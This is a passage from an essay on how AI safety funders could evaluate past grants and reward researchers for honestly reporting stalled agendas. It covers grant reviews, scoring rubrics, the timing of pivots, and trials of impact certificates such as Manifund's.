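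One commenter thought a fund might reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation. Another estimated that $60,000 would pay for a review of three years of grants at $1 million a year. Two percent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety spending in 2026 would be about $20 million, far more than it could spend on the qualified reviewers available. Coefficient Giving has published the accuracy of its staff's forecasts, but it doesn't appear to have published a grant-by-grant review of the alignment research it has funded.

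A much fuller public review comes from a programme that funds many causes. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed 73 grants from two rounds totalling about $3 million. One recipient, who was studying how the brain represents uncertainty, found the work harder than expected, switched to something else and returned the money. Alexander wrote, "I appreciate his honesty." Thanking him was a decent response, but the researcher received no other reward for giving up the money.

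Alexander sometimes judged the decision to fund a project separately from its result. A journal that closed after publishing articles of mixed quality had done about as well as Alexander expected, and it had been a cheap risk. A project to make open-source vaccines mostly fizzled out, and Alexander thought this should have been predictable. Both judgements rely on Alexander's memory of what seemed likely years earlier, and knowing the results could easily have changed that memory.

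Another team had been writing software to check drug trial designs, then moved to AI safety when GPT-4 came out. Alexander remarked that the programme "(almost) always approves" of such moves. Even if that was partly a joke, it shows how a reviewer who favours the new field can credit a pivot without asking whether the evidence justified leaving the old project.

Manifund has reviewed its AI safety grants mainly by looking at the most successful ones. *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few big successes can prove a programme's value. Its main example is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, and Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has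 spent on all its regrants. This measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, not how much safer it made AI. By the same measure, a group that honestly shut itself down would be worth nothing. Manifund also praises Neuronpedia for moving from a game to widely used interpretability tools, but this praise came after the pivot had succeeded.

An earlier Manifund review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, handled Timaeus better. Richardson explained that the 2023 grant would succeed if it established whether the group's agenda was worth pursuing, so a convincing "no" would also have been a success. Richardson thought the answer was yes, and so never had to apply this standard to an agenda that had failed.

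The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promises to be "tolerant of failure" and to publish quarterly reports that include an impact assessment. The first is due before the end of 2026. The fund could make the reports more useful by stating how many grantees changed direction and how many of those it funded again. The old fund's record still matters because *Closing the LTFF* attributes it mostly to the judgement of particular people, some of whom now make grants through Lightcone Commons.

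### Praise for research that didn't work out

Praise takes much less work than a review. In the same May 2026 post where Braun complained about incentives, Braun celebrated people who had pursued ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. This included people whose work others could see would go nowhere, as long as it wasn't likely to do active harm. Braun had meant to list names, but felt uncomfortable choosing them without a more thorough analysis, which didn't seem worth the effort.

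Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that Braun should have praised only directions that Braun was "glad (at least ex ante)" people had pursued, given what they knew beforehand. Shlegeris felt this way about ARC's work but not about mechanistic interpretability. He thought it had occupied people who could have done something more useful, and that its ambitious atmosphere had probably made the research worse.

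Braun then separated two groups that the post had combined: people who had given up money and prestige for research they believed in, whether ambitious or not, and people who had tried to solve fundamental problems. Braun thought praise for the first group was uncontroversial, but praise for the second depended on how much more valuable ambitious work was than incremental work. Braun thought the difference was larger than Shlegeris seemed to, and listed some interpretability and agent foundations work among the good bets.

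Shlegeris's test is better for deciding who gets money, since a funder that rewarded courage alone would fund bad plans. But judging work by what people knew beforehand removes only the effect of luck, so Braun and Shlegeris could read the same 2021 file and still disagree about whether the research was worth trying.

Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in the discussion that recent grants for more ambitious work totaled $40 million. He added that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on such work and that he was trying to make this happen. More funding could help researchers start another ambitious project after one fails, but the failure might still count against them. Another commenter noted that praise doesn't cover living expenses.

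### The dispute over scoring rubrics

A reviewer can't judge an old decision without knowing what the funder was looking for. One critic has argued that the major AI safety funders mostly make this impossible, because they judge applications informally, without a written rubric that gives points for each criterion. The critic had a grievance, having run an AI policy group that several of these funders had turned down, but had also spent five years running scored competitions for homelessness grants.

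One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund used formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that groups would do things just to score points, such as holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that several foundations do publish rubrics, that a good one would also score the quality of the meetings, and that grantmakers could override the total score if they explained why.

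The charge is partly right. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, and a later reviewer can't tell from a single number why anyone liked a proposal. Open Philanthropy published its main considerations for AI governance grants without saying how it weighed them. The charge fits the Alignment Project less well, since it assessed applications against named criteria. The critic was also writing mostly about policy and advocacy, not alignment research.

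The homelessness rubrics would be a bad model for research, though. They gave points for measured results, such as the share of clients with health insurance, so providers could largely work out whether they would be renewed. In alignment, scoring results this way would amount to a result milestone and would punish honest failures. A better rubric would score researchers on whether they named a test that the agenda could fail, ran it when promised and acted on the result.

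### Was the pivot timely?

Reviewers can answer the last of these questions without deciding whether the agenda was a good idea. They can compare when the evidence turned against the agenda with when the researcher changed course.

The $300,000 grant for 18 months of work costs the funder about $16,700 a month. Suppose the decisive test fails in month 6. A researcher who changes direction in month 8 has spent about $33,000 on the old agenda since the test failed, while one who waits until month 15 has spent $150,000. A third researcher gives up in month 3, after one disappointing result and before running the test. That researcher spent no money on an agenda already shown to have failed, but the abandoned agenda may have been a good one. A reviewer who looked only at results would count all three projects as failures and miss the differences between these decisions.

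The funder could give researchers more credit at renewal for reporting promptly, but it should still give some for reporting late. If a prompt report in the renewal example gave a 75% chance of renewal and a late one 62%, delay would cost the researcher $26,000 on average, but reporting late would still be better than staying silent, which gives a 60% chance. If the funder gave no credit after a strict deadline, anyone who missed it would have a reason to stay silent.

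Researchers could try to keep the funder from starting to count by never running the decisive test. The funder should therefore count from the date when the researchers had agreed to run it, unless they had a good reason for the delay. The starting date is easier to find when a public event overtakes an agenda, as happened with GPT-4 and the team working on drug trials. It is harder to find when the work is private. For example, outsiders can't tell when MIRI's researchers first had good reason to stop the project they gave up in 2020.

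Hindsight is a serious problem in these reviews, because a reviewer who knows that an agenda failed will see the early warnings as clearer than they were. A registered prediction helps, since the funder and the researchers have already agreed what would count as bad news. Without one, the funder could give reviewers the evidence in monthly instalments, with names and later results removed, and ask after each whether they would continue the project. It should include a few projects that looked bad early on and later succeeded. If the reviewers would have stopped those too, they are probably judging that all the projects should have stopped earlier than the evidence justified.

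The dates will also be rough, since two careful reviewers could easily disagree by several months, so the funder should use broad categories such as early, timely and late. A researcher may change agendas only once in five years, so the funder shouldn't treat one late pivot as proof of bad judgement. It can learn more by comparing dozens of grants, for instance to see whether people on short grants hold on to an agenda longer than people on long ones.

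It may be harder to find reviewers without a stake in the answer. Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, so the pool is probably small. One commenter on Braun's post thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the more ambitious proposals, and that many of them had strong opinions and favourite research directions. Shlegeris knows a lot about interpretability partly because Redwood used to work on it, but Redwood's current agenda competes with it for researchers and money. A funder that excluded everyone with such a conflict of interest might have no qualified reviewers.

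The funder could instead pair a reviewer from a rival agenda with a sympathetic one, and ask both to judge when the agenda failed the standards that the researcher set at the start. Even a reviewer who always thought the agenda was hopeless can do this. If the two reviewers' dates are a few months apart, the funder can be fairly confident in giving credit for timing. If the dates are years apart, it shouldn't reward or penalise anyone for timing.

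## Impact certificates and payment after results are known

A funder that can judge finished work fairly could also fund it retroactively. In the simplest version described in Alexander's *Impact Markets*, a funder announces that it will reward people who do good things, and later pays some of them. This amounts to a prize, which doesn't help a researcher who needs a salary while doing the work.

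With impact certificates, investors provide money up front by buying shares from the researcher. They collect their part of the payment if a funder later judges the work valuable. The funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, and the investors take on much of the risk.

### What a negative result would be worth

Suppose a funder promises $80,000 if a project succeeds and $20,000 for a well-documented negative result. If the project has a 25% chance of success, those payments are worth $20,000 and $15,000 on average. The project is therefore worth $35,000 before its result is known, and a 30% share should sell for $10,500. If negative results earned nothing, the same share would sell for $6,000. Investors would actually pay less, because they want a profit and can't be sure the funder will pay.

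The promise to pay for negative results rewards honesty. If the project fails, a researcher who kept 70% of the shares gets $14,000 for documenting the failure, but they could still try to pass it off as a success. If researchers who are caught get nothing, honesty pays better only when the funder would believe the false claim less than a quarter of the time, since the full payment is $20,000 for a documented failure and $80,000 for a success. The investors would also profit from the deception, so the funder can't count on them to expose it.

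A researcher who sells shares also gives up part of the reward for reporting honestly. Someone who sold 70% would receive $24,500 up front but only $6,000 for documenting a failure, which is less than the $7,000 it would cost to spend a month on the report. Researchers without savings need to sell the most shares, so they would have the least financial reason to write one.

Even $14,000 is far less than the $37,000 needed in the renewal example to make a researcher reveal a stall and write it up. To give that much to someone who kept 70% of the shares, the funder would have to pay about $53,000 for a negative result. But then a project with no chance of success would also be worth $53,000, so the funder would have to refuse to pay for failures that anyone could have predicted.

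### From the Impact Purchase to Manifund

Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact in a blog post and later tested the idea with Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. In 2015 they announced the Impact Purchase in *$10k of experimental EA funding*. They planned to buy certificates in ten rounds of $1,000.

The first round had eight submissions. According to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the buyers paid $600 for half of a blog post about donation matching and $400 for 3% of the work of organising a series of parties for readers of an online novel. These prices imply a value of $1,200 for the whole post and about $13,300 for all the organising. The buyers stressed that their evaluations were very rough.

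The Impact Purchase bought only finished work, so it couldn't help anyone start a project. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, acknowledged that projects still needed initial funding. They suggested that people build on small successes, pay for their own work or find an interested philanthropist. By the time of *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015), they had spent half of the $10,000 and simplified the application to a one-sentence description, an optional link and a price.

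Manifund added the investors. Austin Chen and others built its first website for Scott Alexander, who wanted a new way to fund projects after his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), made its first grants. Three trials followed.

| Trial | Money from investors | Retroactive money |
|---|---|---|
| ACX forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $33,220 for 18 projects | About $31,000 |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | No published total | $16,000 for 12 projects |
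| ACX Grants impact market, 2024 | About $50,000 for 12 projects | No announced payment |

### The forecasting mini-grants

Alexander promised at least $20,000 for projects related to forecasting. Six months after investors bought shares, five judges valued each project, and he offered to buy the certificates at the median price. According to Alexander's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, only one of the 18 projects made a profit at those prices. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked. Even if investors had owned every share, they would have lost about 6% overall.

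The profitable project was a university class on rationality and charitable giving. Its founder had sold all the shares for $300, and the judges valued them at $7,500. The investor therefore got back 25 times their money. The founder got nothing more, although Alexander invited him to ask for help with other expenses. Other founders kept some shares in their projects. One who kept 25% of a betting tool earned $2,300, and its investors turned $4,000 into $6,900.

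The investors were supposed to predict what the judges would value, but often didn't. They put $8,000 into subsidising bets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and the judges struggled to see the benefit. Most of that money came from a relative of the project's founder, so this is weak evidence about investors in general. Nobody invested in a news site built around forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000.

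The judges weren't very sure of their own prices. In *Austin's Scores*, Chen wrote that he could imagine changing any of his valuations by a factor of two. He also felt influenced by how much time and money a project had used, not only by what it had achieved. A judge who makes this mistake would reward a researcher for spending longer on a stalled agenda.

Alexander came closest to rewarding candour in the case of an unfinished project to create an impact market for journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let the founder and main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and a later payment of up to $10,000 if the project succeeded, with nothing if it failed. If success would earn the full $10,000, waiting makes sense only if they think the project has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. Someone who knew that the project had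 stalled would take the $1,000, and so reveal that it had. A funder could offer alignment researchers the same choice to learn whether their projects have stalled, though it would need to offer much more than $1,000 to anyone hoping for a renewal.

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. It had shown that an impact market could operate and pay people, but not that investors chose projects better than a grantmaker would.

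### Later rounds and the missing payments

The Manifold Community Fund ran from November 2023 to February 2024 and paid for projects that helped users of Manifold, the prediction market site Chen co-founded. Manifund offered to buy the projects' impact certificates every month, but no holder accepted until the final round. The offers covered only work done so far, and the holders expected the finished projects to be worth more. The best projects had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would probably have worked as well.

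It also tried certificates for essays in a $225,000 contest that Open Philanthropy ran on the future of AI. Only five entrants created certificates, and none of them won.

In the more ambitious 2024 round, Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to his favourite applicants and let many of the others sell certificates. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects at a combined valuation of about $200,000. Manifund had to attract interest by giving 24 people $500 each to invest. Investors could use any returns only for charity, which avoided some legal problems but removed the chance of personal profit.

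In this round, buyers were supposed to estimate what they would have paid for a project in advance, then adjust for its success. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for one that did. The rule set no price for a project that failed but was still useful. Alexander also said he wouldn't buy certificates he valued at less than half their starting price, which could exclude a modest payment for a negative result.

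Five charitable funds were supposed to consider buying certificates in 2025, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the next round of Alexander's own grants. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) listed four of them and said only that they had "expressed interest" in giving prizes. In October 2025, Alexander wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce them later. He may have meant buying the 2024 certificates or creating new ones.

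There seems to have been no announcement since. The prediction market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* was still open in September 2025, and was to settle once the major funds had announced their decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so the investors have lost one of their few potential buyers. Alexander had warned them that the certificates could become worthless.

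The two smaller trials paid out, but the largest apparently hasn't. None of the published accounts describes a payment for a negative result or a pivot, so the trials can't show whether certificates would make researchers more honest about a stalled agenda.

### Why Manifund moved on

In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), Chen writes that he proposed a session on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up.

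By then, Manifund had shifted mainly to regranting and running a general funding platform. Chen traces the change to 2023, when Manifund had nothing to do for six months while it waited for the mini-grant projects to finish. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund, suggested that it try regranting and introduced it to a donor. Certificates took months to produce feedback, while regrantors could fund projects immediately.

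Chen still thinks impact markets are the best way we know of to coordinate charity on a large scale. But he admits that his plan to prove their value through small trials "didn't pan out", because small projects don't justify the complexity and few people have the skills of a good early investor. He now hopes to start with demonstrations that use imaginary money. These could help donors compare projects, but they wouldn't provide income to a researcher between agendas.

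One critic replied that most of the work a market funded would have happened anyway, and that people won't respond to a reward they aren't sure of getting. The trials support both points. The forecast news site and the best Manifold community projects went ahead without investors, and holders of the 2024 certificates still don't know whether anyone will buy them.

The critic suggested limiting a market to a small group, such as graduates of one fellowship, giving successful grantees extra money to use as they wished, or paying generously for large amounts of finished work. Chen thought all three were reasonable, but he hoped for one system covering every cause and worried that a small market would become little more than a prize. He thought Coefficient Giving was already doing something like rewarding successful grantees with its large grants to Resolution and Redwood, although he would also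 like early funders to get their money back. Manifund has little money of its own, but it would help with payments for finished work if a donor came forward. It is still unclear whether most of the work would have happened anyway.

That objection matters less when the aim is honesty. A researcher might have done the research without a certificate but never written up its failure, so a payment for negative results could still change what they do. Uncertainty about payment is a bigger problem. In the example above, if the researcher who kept 70% of the shares thinks the funder is only 50% likely to pay, the $14,000 for a negative result is worth $7,000 to them, just enough to cover the month of writing. A funder could fix this by giving the money to a third party at the start, with written rules for releasing it.

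### Rewarding harmful gambles

Certificates could also encourage people to take risks that could seriously harm others. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out that certificate holders profit if a project does good but lose nothing extra if it does harm. Suppose a new training method is equally likely to do $100,000 worth of good by making models safer, or $300,000 worth of harm by helping someone build dangerous ones. On average it does $100,000 of harm. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so investors who expect a funder to pay for good results would value the project at $50,000.

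Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think this problem is hard to fix, especially if investors can resell their shares. They also argue that an impact market is itself such a gamble. The people building one should therefore accept only money granted in advance, so that they have no financial reason to ignore the danger.

Denis, Dony and Matt, who were running a retroactive contest for forum posts, responded by cancelling the next contest and promising to consult Christiano, Alexander and others, but they kept the current contest going. Other defenders replied that start-up investors also avoid paying for much of the harm they cause. They added that the final buyer can refuse to reward a project that looked reckless at the start, even if it turned out well.

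Alexander took precautions like these in 2024. *Manifund*, an archive of passages from his blog, reproduces his plan to screen out projects that risked severe harm before they reached the market. He thought AI safety was especially dangerous in this way. He also planned to encourage the final buyers not to pay for projects that they thought could have caused harm, given what people knew beforehand.

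This would help only if buyers can recognise such projects, and experts still disagree about whether starting OpenAI was a good bet. Outcome bias would make it harder for buyers to turn down a reckless project that happened to succeed. One lenient buyer may also be enough to keep the price up. If each of ten independent buyers has a 5% chance of paying for a reckless project, the chance that at least one will pay is about 40%.

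The argument is therefore stronger against an open market than against one careful funder that promises to pay for particular projects. Most reports of a stalled agenda wouldn't be dangerous in this way. But paying for negative results makes a risky project slightly more attractive, since a harmless failure also earns something. The funder should state in advance that work that causes harm doesn't qualify as a negative result.

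Another problem is that if ordinary funders choose first, as Alexander did in 2024, investors mainly see the projects those funders rejected. Some will be good ideas that the funders misunderstood, but others will be projects they turned down because they seemed harmful.

### Who owns the value after a pivot?

Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Why certificates?*, compare buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the company that makes it. That works well for finished research. But if a researcher sells shares in an unfinished project and then changes agendas, the investors will want to know whether they own part of the new work.

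Suppose the researcher has sold in advance a 30% share of a project valued at $35,000. Six months later the project fails, and the researcher documents the failure and starts a new one. The funder pays $20,000 for the negative result and eventually $80,000 for the new project. How much the investors get depends on what their shares cover.

| What the 30% share covers | Investors receive | Researcher receives |
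|---|---|---|
| The original project only | $6,000 | $94,000 |
| All the researcher's work | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| The original project and half as large a share of the new one | $18,000 | $82,000 |

If the shares cover only the original project, the researcher is free to leave it but may do so too readily. While the old project is going well, their 70% is worth $24,500. They would own all of a new project, so they would gain by moving to one worth $25,000, even though the old one is worth $35,000 in total. They could also rename the same work and claim that the investors had no share in it. Investors who expected this would pay less at the start.

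If the shares are in the person rather than the project, the researcher keeps 70% of either project and gains by switching only when the new one is worth more, which is the right incentive for a pivot. But a researcher who once needed $10,500 could owe 30% of every later reward, so the agreement would need a time limit. Shares in a person also get complicated when colleagues do part of the work. In *Rounds 1*, Christiano and Grace (2015) listed projects with several contributors among the difficulties they had met when buying finished work.

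A partial share of the new project is a reasonable compromise if the investors' money paid for about half of it. The researcher would still have some reason to leave a healthy project too early, but only for a new one worth more than about $28,800. Someone would have to check how much of the investors' money went into the new project, and the researcher and investors should agree on who will do this before any shares change hands.

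Timaeus, which merged into Resolution, shows how much could depend on the rule. It began as a planned six-month project and raised about $600,000 in 2023. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), a post from Manifund, credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant and calculates that the first funders' stake would have grown 53-fold. Manifund chose 20% as a conservative guess, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The stake would have grown about 13-fold at 5% and about 133-fold at 50%. If the shares had covered only the original project, the first funders would own none of Resolution.

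One reader of the post suggested paying early funders back. If a small funder gave a group $50,000 and a large one later gave it $500,000, the small funder would get its $50,000 back out of the larger grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar for some of its faster grants. Repayment avoids arguments about credit, but if the group honestly reported that its agenda had failed and then shut down, the early funder would get nothing, because there would be no larger grant to repay it from.

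Chen would prefer that more charitable founders start ordinary companies instead. In a reply to readers of *What happened to impact markets?*, he explained that small funders could buy shares in a company, and large funders could later pay it a prize or invest at a higher price. Shareholders keep their shares when a company changes its product, so a pivot wouldn't require a new agreement about ownership. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, has taken outside investment through a public benefit company, a business with a stated social purpose. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026.

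This would suit a lone theorist less well than a group that can sell testing or software, because the theorist would have to run a company as well as do research. Ordinary investors would also have little reason to welcome a report that the company's main idea had failed, unless a funder had promised to pay for the report.
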